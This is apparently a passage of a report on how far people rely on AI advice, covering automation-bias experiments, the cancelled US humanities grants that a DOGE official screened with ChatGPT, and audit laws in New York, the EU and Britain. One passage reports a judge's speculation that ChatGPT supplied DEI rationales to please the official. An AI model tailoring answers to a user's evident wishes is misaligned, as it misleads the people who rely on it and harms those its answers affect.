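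The AI disagreed with the person's initial judgment in about a third of cases. In these cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. A manager who reviewed only the AI's mistakes would be pleased with the 80% figure. The table compares people's choices against two simple rules, using the paper's rounded figures for 100 cases.

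| Response to disagreement | Right answers where the AI was right (21 cases) | Right answers where the AI was wrong (13 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change the first answer | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| What people did | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Always adopt the AI's answer | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People adopted 34% of the correct advice and 20% of the incorrect advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But they would have done better by following the advice every time. With a less accurate AI, the same reluctance to follow it would have helped them, so it is hard to say how willing staff should be to change their minds without knowing how often the AI is right when they disagree with it.

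Berger and colleagues propose a different procedure. One person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. They calculate from the existing data that in all ten datasets this would have been more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It would have required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. An agency that worked this way would also have a record of what its staff decided without the AI, which an auditor needs to measure the AI's influence.

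The comparison doesn't show what the same people would have done if they had seen the advice first. Benk and Miller (2026) provide related evidence in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 people in Britain whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, and others saw a recommendation that the researchers had prepared with the language model GPT-4 and set to be right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said yes.

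Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone distinguishes true themes from false ones from how readily they say yes. Let *H* be the share of true themes a person accepts and *F* the share of false ones. *Z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. The two measures are then

ability to distinguish = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

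evidence required = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Without AI, the evidence people required was about 1.16, so they were cautious. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The table shows how these changes would affect someone whose ability to distinguish stayed at 1, an invented figure.

| | Evidence required | True themes accepted | False themes accepted |
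|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.16 | 25% | 5% |
| Recommendation | 0.97 | 32% | 7% |
| Recommendation with explanation | 0.82 | 37% | 9% |

If the task were to detect benefit fraud, the last column would be the share of honest claimants whom officials accused. That share nearly doubles, although officials' ability to recognise fraud stays the same. A trial that compared only overall accuracy could miss this increase. It is less clear that recommendations lower people's standards in general. The same pattern would appear if GPT-4's prepared answers were "yes" more often than participants' own answers would have been, and participants followed some of them.

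### More overrides and better decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess tested how the design of recommendations affects decisions, using an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants, each either good or bad. Participants knew which role an applicant had applied for, while the software had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All applicants for engineering roles were good, compared with 60% for sales and 40% for communications. Either the role or the personality type alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

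One version of the software recommended hiring if at least half of the applicants with that personality type were good. No algorithm given only the type could have been more accurate by itself. A second version left out the engineers, on the assumption that participants would hire them anyway, and recommended whatever was best for the other applicants. This changed the recommendation for only one of the five types, from "hire" to "don't hire". Two further versions made no recommendation for some types, leaving participants to use their own knowledge.

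| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | none possible |
| Most accurate by itself | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Best for applicants other than engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Most accurate by itself, but silent for some types | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Best for other applicants, and silent for some types | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Of the four groups with recommendations, the group that overrode the fewest made the worst decisions. In the second version, the software advised against some good engineers, but participants often recognised the mistake and hired them. An output audit would have rated the first version higher, because it counts those recommendations as errors even if the person can easily correct them. The experiment supports McLaughlin and Spiess's earlier theoretical argument that the best recommendation can differ from the best decision.

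Unlike most officials, the participants could look at a chart showing how role and personality type determined who was good, and they could see the software's rule on the screen. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations got at least one question about their version wrong. The benefits of the better designs were clearer among those who answered every question correctly. An agency whose staff don't know what the software leaves out should probably expect smaller benefits.

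### Lawyers who hardly used the software

The researchers showed the recommendation to all of these participants, but people at work can choose not to look at it. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave software that predicts criminal sentences to public defenders, who represent defendants who can't afford a lawyer. The public defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand but used the software so little that the researchers could not evaluate its effect on sentencing.

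In tests, the software predicted sentences more accurately than the lawyers did. In interviews, some lawyers said they distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had. This missing information is a good reason to override a particular prediction but a weaker reason never to look at one, since a lawyer can combine the forecast with what she knows about the client. Abrams and colleagues also found that lawyers doubted the benefits and were slow to change how they worked. A more accurate forecast may also be of limited use to a lawyer who would argue for the lowest possible sentence anyway.

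General hostility to AI is an unlikely explanation. The public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) all had some experience with AI tools, and they described costs, office policies, confidentiality and output quality as barriers to wider use. Judges can be just as uninterested in a tool built for them. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a risk assessment meant to help them identify people for alternative sentences. They called it "useless" and "a waste of time".

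People who never open the software aren't really overriding it when their decisions differ from its recommendations. Some of their decisions will also match its recommendations, as the Dane County judge's did in cases without the printout. To interpret the agreement rate, an auditor would need to know how often staff looked at the recommendations. The software's access logs could show this.

Low use also makes the effect of recommendations smaller in practice than in the laboratory. If seeing a recommendation changes 20% of decisions, and officials look at it in one case out of ten, recommendations change about 2% of all decisions. The true figure could be higher if officials look mainly when they are undecided, or lower if they look only to confirm a choice they have already made.

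### From invented cases to real ones

The size of an effect in an experiment is a poor guide to its size on the job. In the résumé task, the most extreme recommendations raised the share of people who chose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs by about 40 points. In Dane County, showing the judge the printout raised the use of cash bail by only nine points in cases where the software recommended cash bail. The judge could weigh the recommendation against a police account, arguments from two lawyers and years of habit, while the résumé readers had four minutes to choose among candidates selected to be equally good.

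Laboratory experiments do not always exaggerate how often people follow advice. Participants can usually reject advice as easily as they accept it, whereas officials in Sweden and Poland faced paperwork or restrictive rules if they wanted to depart from it. Staff also see the same tool hundreds of times. They may stop checking its advice if it is usually right, or stop reading it if it is not, and an experiment with four or ten rounds is too short to show either change.

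Participants also have little to lose. The Dutch researchers promised anonymity, the cadets received a small amount of course credit just for finishing, and participants in the hiring game got a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was correct. None of these experiments varied whether participants would have to justify their choices to anyone, so they can't test the idea that officials follow recommendations to protect themselves from blame. The evidence for that idea comes from real judges and caseworkers. An inexpensive way to start testing it would be to run a version of the teacher experiment in which some participants had to defend their decision to a parent or a school inspector.

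Experiments are more useful for ruling out simple explanations. A high rate of agreement with software, say 90%, does not by itself show that officials trust machines too much. The Dutch and aircraft experiments are good evidence against a general preference for machine advice over human advice, and the résumé experiment shows that people can often agree with advice even when they think poorly of it. An agency would still have to measure its own staff's behaviour to learn which explanation applies to them.

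### Single scores and current language models

Most of these experiments used a number, a label or a one-word suggestion, much like the older tools in courts and employment offices. A current language model can also give reasons and respond to objections. The résumé experiment derived its moderate racial preferences from language models, and Benk and Miller used prepared text from GPT-4, but participants could not discuss the case with the model in either experiment.

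In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw an explanation needed the least evidence. In the data from Berger and colleagues, explanations did not make dermatologists more accurate than plain advice did. Both used fixed explanations, so they give only a rough idea of the effect of a model that can answer a doctor's specific doubt. Such a model might be more persuasive, whether or not it is right.

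Newer models also make fewer mistakes than the advisers in these experiments, several of which were wrong in a quarter to half of cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software could therefore lead to both fewer bad decisions and more deference. Suppose a model is wrong in 30 of 100 cases and officials follow six of those mistakes. If a better model is wrong in only five cases and officials follow three of those mistakes, they make half as many bad decisions, but they catch 40% of the model's mistakes instead of 80%, so a person affected by a mistake has less chance of having it corrected.

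With a chatbot, the user can also influence the recommendation. A résumé reader in Wilson's experiment couldn't change the AI's list, but an official who dislikes a chatbot's answer can rephrase the question and ask again. The final answer may then match her decision because she kept asking until it did, much as a Polish official could choose the interview answers that led to the profile she wanted. Experiments that show everyone the same fixed advice can't detect this, nor can audits that send the model standard questions.

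## ChatGPT and the cancelled US humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had awarded to scholars, writers, museums and archives. An official had first asked ChatGPT about most of the grants. Grant holders sued, and the lawsuit made public his question, ChatGPT's answers, and emails and testimony about how he and his colleagues used those answers.

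The official, Justin Fox, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025. He and a colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, were in their twenties and had never before worked in government or awarded grants. The fullest account of what they did is *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, by McMahon, the federal judge who decided the case in May 2026.

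### A one-line question about 1,162 grants

ChatGPT was one of several methods officials used to label the grants. The President had ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

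Fox separately searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. He had started this work before he and Cavanaugh first met the agency's leaders on 12 March 2025. The agency sent them the staff ratings the next day.

Fox then used ChatGPT on the grants that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave it each grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give an explanation in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

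Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff ratings. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has published the court exhibits with short descriptions. According to ACLS (2026), Fox simply marked all the grants that staff had flagged as involving DEI.

Almost anything can relate "at all" to DEI, and many of ChatGPT's answers were strange. It answered "Yes" for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany because the project celebrated Dutch colonial culture. It also flagged an edition of ancient Roman laws, a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments, and a project preserving old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It flagged a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but not one in which veterans in West Texas would read war literature.

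An auditor with only these answers could have shown that the tool was unreliable and that it often flagged projects because they concerned a particular race, religion or sex. She would probably have predicted that the government would cancel the grants marked "Yes", but not that it would also cancel many of those marked "No".

### How many cancelled grants ChatGPT had not flagged

Of the four relevant published figures, the number of descriptions Fox submitted comes from the list of exhibits that ACLS published, and the other three come from McMahon. Neither source gives the number of cancelled grants for which ChatGPT had answered "No" or whose descriptions Fox had never submitted.

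| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Cancelled grants that officials had marked as related to DEI |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's lists to cancel |
| About 40 | Grants from the Biden years that survived |

If these figures refer to the same set of grants and each description belongs to a different grant, about 420 grants were on the cancellation lists without a DEI mark (1,477 − 1,057), and at least 315 of the cancelled grants were never submitted to ChatGPT (1,477 − 1,162). That second number rises to about 355 if the 40 or so surviving grants were all among those Fox submitted.

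It is harder to say how many of the 1,057 grants ChatGPT had flagged. After discussing ChatGPT's answers, McMahon writes that officials identified the grants "in this manner", which suggests that ChatGPT flagged them all. But she cites the final list of cancelled grants for the figure, and she places the grant holders in a group defined as everyone whose grant had been marked as DEI by officials. Since Fox had also marked the grants that staff flagged, the 1,057 probably include those. The table shows both possibilities. The right-hand column assumes that staff had flagged all the cancelled grants that Fox did not submit.

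| Cancelled grants | If ChatGPT flagged all 1,057 | If the 1,057 include grants flagged by staff |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answered "Yes" | 1,057 | 702 to 742 |
| ChatGPT answered "No" | 65 to 105 | 420 |
| Never submitted | 315 to 355 | 315 to 355 |
| Total without a "Yes" from ChatGPT | 420 | 735 to 775 |

So officials cancelled at least 420 grants that ChatGPT had not flagged. That is more than a quarter of all cancelled grants, and the true share may be about half. These estimates depend on the total of 1,477 cancelled grants, which is approximate. McMahon elsewhere refers only to "more than 1,400", and if the total were exactly 1,400, the minimum would be about 340. Comparing the released spreadsheets grant by grant could give the exact number.

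Other numbers in the court records are easy to confuse with these. Cavanaugh sent the agency a list of 1,295 grants on 12 March, before the final lists existed. Fox later reported delivering 1,208 of 1,220 cancellation notices, but that count covers only grants to organisations.

### Why a close match proves little

Nearly every "Yes" from ChatGPT seems to have led to a cancellation. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep. The government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. This might suggest that Fox did whatever ChatGPT recommended.

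But officials cancelled about 97% of all the grants. If Fox had flagged grants by tossing a coin, about 97% of the flagged grants would still have been cancelled. About 28 of 1,057 randomly chosen grants would be expected to survive, so even if officials cancelled every one of the 1,057 flagged grants, that is only about 28 more than expected by chance.

The "No" answers are more revealing, because they apparently did little to protect a grant. Officials cancelled at least 62% or at least 91% of the grants for which ChatGPT had answered "No", depending on how one reads the 1,057. The West Texas veterans' project may have been among those cancelled. McMahon contrasts it with the Chinese American project, which officials marked for termination. That may suggest the West Texas project survived, but most of the surviving grants were for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.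 Both veterans' projects may have lost their funding, even though ChatGPT treated them differently.

ChatGPT's labels also overlapped with Fox's keyword list. ChatGPT flagged a study of the deaths of Native American children at government boarding schools, but "Native" was on the list, and Fox testified that he had checked every description against it. The cancellation therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT's answer made any difference.

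Measuring ChatGPT's influence would require knowing what Fox and Cavanaugh would have cancelled without it. There is good evidence that they already wanted to cancel a great deal. On the day they first met the agency's leaders, Cavanaugh sent a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants" and wrote that the unspent money could "presumably be clawed back". Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible. Fox testified that he reviewed the grants rated "not applicable" to find more to put "on the road to termination". The officials therefore seem to have used ChatGPT at least partly to justify cancellations they wanted anyway.

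ChatGPT may still have had some influence. Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, recalled that the review focused on DEI at first, and that Fox and Cavanaugh later made clear it covered any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. If they did start with the narrower aim, a "Yes" from ChatGPT could have put a grant that staff had cleared on the list. It could also have kept a grant from being among the 40 or so that survived. ChatGPT probably had a large effect on the reasons recorded in the spreadsheet and a much smaller one on which grants were cancelled.

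Dated drafts of the lists could help test whether ChatGPT's answers influenced which grants were cancelled. If a grant was already on a list to cancel before Fox asked ChatGPT about it, the answer can't be the reason it was listed. If it appeared only after ChatGPT answered "Yes", that would be some evidence of influence, though the officials were also widening their criteria at the time.

### Who made the decision

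The cancellation letters carried McDonald's name. An auditor who assumed he made the decisions would have concluded that he agreed with ChatGPT in hundreds of cases, perhaps more than a thousand, which is quite different from what the emails show.

On 31 March, Fox wrote to McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this". He added that DOGE would prefer McDonald to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not pressured them and that saying so was a tactic to speed things up.

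The next day McDonald asked Fox to spare the grants whose "DEI Rationale" showed no connection to DEI. He also wrote that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding" for any of the projects. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the request. DOGE staff then wrote and sent the letters and typed McDonald's name at the bottom.

McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him examples, he rejected several, including the one for flagging a project to digitise old medical books with movable paper flaps. He had noticed that some of the advice was poor and tried to override it, but he lacked the power. The cancellations would therefore be weak evidence that he had automation bias.

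Fox, by contrast, defended ChatGPT's answers under oath. He agreed with ChatGPT that a documentary about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust was related to DEI, because it focused on Jewish culture and on the marginalised voices of women. If he already held this view in March 2025, he might have flagged the film without ChatGPT. But he testified ten months later, when he had a reason to defend what he had done.

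The letters did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, and said that the agency was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. McMahon ruled that this set was incomplete, and the government then produced about 3,700 more. Until then, nobody outside government had any of ChatGPT's answers to audit.

Even this larger set is incomplete, because Fox and Cavanaugh also used Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete automatically. Both testified that they had used it mainly for logistics and brief updates. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions over the lost messages, but McMahon refused because the loss had not harmed their case and they had not shown that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence. The messages might still have helped measure ChatGPT's influence by showing whether Fox had settled on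 particular grants before he asked ChatGPT about them.

### The government's defence and the ruling

The government argued that the cancellations were lawful steps to carry out the President's orders. Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reports that the government also defended them as lawful steps to reduce discretionary spending. The government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified to this. It also argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to identify how a grant might relate to DEI, and that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

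Officials cancelled hundreds of grants without a "Yes" from ChatGPT, which fits fairly well with the claim that it played a limited role. But that claim is an odd defence, because a smaller role for ChatGPT means that the officials' own choices played a larger one.

McMahon rejected the attempt to separate the government from ChatGPT, which she called "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and she found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully checked them. She ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She also found from the emails that DOGE had made the decisions and that McDonald's signature was a "fig leaf".

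McMahon's findings about motive don't establish how much ChatGPT influenced the cancellations. She concluded that officials had cancelled the 1,057 grants because of their perceived connection to DEI "and that basis alone". She also found that they had flagged grants because they dated from the Biden years. If either reason was enough, a grant would have been cancelled even if ChatGPT had answered "No". McMahon held both reasons unconstitutional, so she didn't need to determine which grants would have survived without ChatGPT. That question could matter more under laws that depend on how far a person relied on software.

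She speculates that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox was looking for reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please him. This is possible if he submitted the descriptions in one long conversation, but the opinion does not establish that he did. The words "relate at all" could explain most of the strange answers even if ChatGPT made no such inference.

The ruling bars the government from enforcing the cancellations and requires it to withdraw the letters, but it doesn't order immediate payment. It may not be final, as Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a legal think tank's page on the case, lists the equal protection question as before the federal appeals court for the region. The plaintiffs have pursued a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, with a hearing set for 29 May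 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

### What rerunning the question could show

Because the question and the grant descriptions are public, anyone can put them to a language model again. To test the effect of the wording, a researcher could replace "relate at all to DEI" with "have DEI as its main purpose", or add a definition, and count how many answers change. If most of the "Yes" answers disappeared, Fox's wording would be largely responsible for them. A researcher could also test McMahon's suggestion by comparing answers from one long conversation with answers from separate ones.

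Asking ChatGPT the same question again is a much worse way to find out what it told Fox. The opinion does not identify the version he used, and that version may no longer be available, like some of the models in Facchini's audit. A newer model might be better at recognising that a house restoration has nothing to do with DEI, and a researcher who used one could wrongly conclude that Fox had ignored sensible advice.

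Answers can also vary between runs of the same model. Suppose it answers "Yes" to a given description with probability *p*. The chance that a single rerun gives the same answer as the original is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If *p* is 80%, this comes to 68%, so nearly a third of reruns would give a different answer from the one Fox saw. Repeating the question many times would give a good estimate of *p* but would not show which answer he received.

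The wording of the question is slightly uncertain. McMahon's quotation leaves out an instruction, included in the version ACLS published, not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Yet the answer about the West Texas veterans begins with "This initiative", and the one about the plastics industry begins with "This description". Fox may have added the instruction partway through, or ChatGPT may not have followed it. The plastics answer also exceeds the 120-character limit and ends with the hashtag "#DEI", although neither version of the question includes a request for a hashtag.

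ChatGPT's original answers are on record, which makes the grants a useful test of the method. A researcher could rerun the question on several current models and measure how often they reproduce the recorded answers. The result would give some idea of how far to trust a rerun when an agency has disclosed its question but not the answers.

Even an accurate rerun would not reveal what officials did with ChatGPT's answers. Someone who had those answers but no list of cancelled grants would have predicted that hundreds of grants would survive, but only about 40 did.

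The surviving grants are the best place to look for an effect of ChatGPT's answers. They included a project on the records of a Jewish organisation and one to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an encyclopaedia of Virginia, and McDonald could not explain why either had been kept. If ChatGPT answered "Yes" about as often for the surviving grants as for the cancelled ones, its answers probably had little to do with which ones survived. If it answered "No" for nearly all the survivors, that would fit Cavanaugh's testimony that a grant related to DEI could not be kept. It wouldn't prove that the grants survived because of the answers, though, since officials may have spared projects on the papers of presidents and scientists for other reasons, and ChatGPT may have been less likely to connect such projects with DEI.

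## Laws that require audits or depend on how far a person relied on the machine

The judge in the humanities grants case could rule without deciding how much ChatGPT had influenced the cancellations, but other laws depend on how much people relied on a machine. A New York City law requires bias audits of hiring software only if employers give the software enough weight, and data protection laws in the EU and Britain give people extra rights if a machine in effect made the decision.

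### The ratio that New York employers must publish

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the auditor must calculate. For each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, the main figure is

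impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

In one of the rule's examples, 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants move forward. Their selection rates are 43.6% and 51.7%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but it requires employers to publish theirs.

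A ratio of 0.84 for the software's selections may differ from the ratio for interviews. If recruiters interviewed all the white applicants the software selected but only 85% of the Black ones, the ratio for interviews would be 0.72. The rule also doesn't make clear whether the software's or the recruiters' selections count. One of its examples concerns women selected for an interview "after use of" the software. If recruiters chose them, the ratio combines the software's recommendations with the recruiters' decisions, and a reader can't separate the two.

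If the software scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers may use a different threshold. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio is 0.33. The audit would have missed this disparity even though the employer followed the scores exactly.

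### Employers judge their own reliance

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software only if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". A rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defines this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's judgment.

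*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, points out that the law can cover one employer and not another even when both use the same model. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips writes in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* that employers can properly treat themselves as outside the law if human managers play the predominant role. But managers who make the final choice can follow the software closely, as participants did in the résumé experiment.

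The bias audit doesn't measure how much weight recruiters give the software, so it can't establish who is covered. To measure that weight, an auditor would need the software's output, the other information about each applicant and the recruiter's decision. She could then check whether the score predicts interviews better than anything else does. The result could still mislead her, since the Dane County judge's decisions matched 70% of the recommendations that the judge had never seen. Hiding the score from recruiters for some randomly chosen applicants would give much better evidence. To find out whether scores are used to overrule recruiters, the employer would also have to record each recruiter's opinion before she saw the score.

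The rule requires employers to publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios, and the date they began using the software. Neither the audit nor the published summary has to include an override log, time per case or written reasons. An employer can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply without measuring how much it relies on the software.

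### Few audits and little checking

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked for audits from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Some of the other employers may have broken the law, but some may not use such software, and others may have decided that they rely on it too little to be covered. The paper calls this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

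The published ratios look more reassuring when counted individually than when counted by audit. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of the 386 ratios in an earlier collection of 13 audit reports were above 0.8. In the paper's own collection of 116 audits, however, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because reports in the earlier collection contained about 30 ratios on average. If 4% of ratios were low and they were spread at random, about 71% of reports of that length would include at least one low ratio (1 − 0.96³⁰).

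Some low ratios are also due to chance. In the DCWP's example, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group being assessed. They accept that this is unlikely. If those applicants resemble the rest, the figure falls to 28%. Some audits were even less connected to real hiring because they used applicant scores from a random number generator. Employers can also use data pooled from several companies, so readers often can't tell how much of an audit concerns the employer that published it.

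The city has done little to check the audits. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of the DCWP told the city council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had not received many complaints. Having few complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's summary of a review by the New York State Comptroller, reports that 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the DCWP. The agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

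The DCWP has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. These could show how recruiters are supposed to use a score, but recruiters may not know how much the score affects their decisions.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A company that only produces scores might seem to be outside this rule, because somebody else decides what to do with the scores.

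In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice rejected, for some scores, a credit agency's argument that its customers made the actual decisions. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the agency, SCHUFA, in Germany. SCHUFA told OQ her score and broadly how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets.

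The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the duty to explain the score would fall only on the lender, which generally lacks the information SCHUFA has.

The Court did not measure how German banks use the scores. It relied on the finding of the German court that had referred the case, which was that too low a score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) also notes this reliance. The national court normally establishes the facts in such proceedings, but this means the judgment is not independent evidence of how much influence the scores have.

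A high refusal rate among people with low scores would not be enough to show influence. The table compares two invented banks.

| | Applicants with low scores refused | Applicants with adequate scores refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 95% | 10% |
| Bank B | 95% | 90% |

Bank B refuses nearly everyone, so its 95% figure shows little about whether it relies on the score, much as ChatGPT's "Yes" answers showed little about why officials cancelled humanities grants. Bank A's decisions follow the score much more closely, but it might have refused the same people anyway because of their income and debts.

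A written policy of refusing anyone below a certain score would be better evidence, as would a sudden rise in refusals just below a cut-off among otherwise similar applicants. A log of loans that staff approved despite a low score, with their reasons, would help show whether the bank allows real exceptions. Article 22 doesn't require lenders to keep such a log or to record how long staff spend on each case. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, but that general duty doesn't specify these records.

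The lender would also hold the most useful records, while the judgment places duties on the credit agency. The same score could be an automated decision when SCHUFA sends it to Bank A but perhaps not when it sends it to Bank B. To prove this, an applicant would need information about other applicants, which neither the lender nor SCHUFA has an obvious reason to give her.

In a later case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held in February 2025 that people subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind it. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. An explanation of how a score was calculated can help someone challenge it, but it doesn't show how strongly a lender relied on the score.

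### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision significantly affects someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026, according to Huq's *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026).

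The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026). Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling, and lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful. The ICO consulted on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), until 29 May 2026. According to Chambers' legal commentary *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The acting head of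 the humanities agency, who lacked the power to spare grants, would fail this test.

Having the authority to change a decision probably isn't enough to count as meaningful involvement. The same Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if nobody has "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, which suggests that an official who could intervene but never looks at the case isn't meaningfully involved.

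Several records could help test involvement, though each has a weakness:

- **Time per case** can reveal that an official approves long files in seconds. But someone who spends an hour on a file may still follow the recommendation without forming her own view.
- **Override logs** show whether officials ever depart from the software. A low override rate could mean that they approve everything, but also that the software is good or that overriding takes too much effort. A high rate shows involvement but not good judgment.
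- **Written reasons** can show what an official considered. They are most useful if she writes them before seeing the recommendation, because otherwise she may only be justifying a conclusion she took from the software.

The Act's provisions on automated decisions require none of these. An organisation must still be able to show that it complies with data protection law, so one that claims meaningful human involvement would be wise to keep evidence of it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

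The test also removes all four safeguards once a person is meaningfully involved, even if the software's recommendations change many of that person's decisions. A claimant refused by an official who read both the file and the software's advice may therefore have fewer specific rights than one refused by the software alone.

### A duty to find out whether the software works

Huq argues that public law can partly fill this gap. British public authorities must take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision, a duty that comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, in northern England. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to proceed with an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. But he had not established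 whether selection could work without the teachers, and Lord Diplock, one of the judges, thought the secretary had not informed himself adequately.

Huq applies this to AI. When an official relies substantially on a recommendation, she should know the facts of the case, and her authority should also have made reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable. The more the authority relies on the system, the more it should find out about it. This duty would apply even where a person is meaningfully involved in the decision and the data protection safeguards don't apply.

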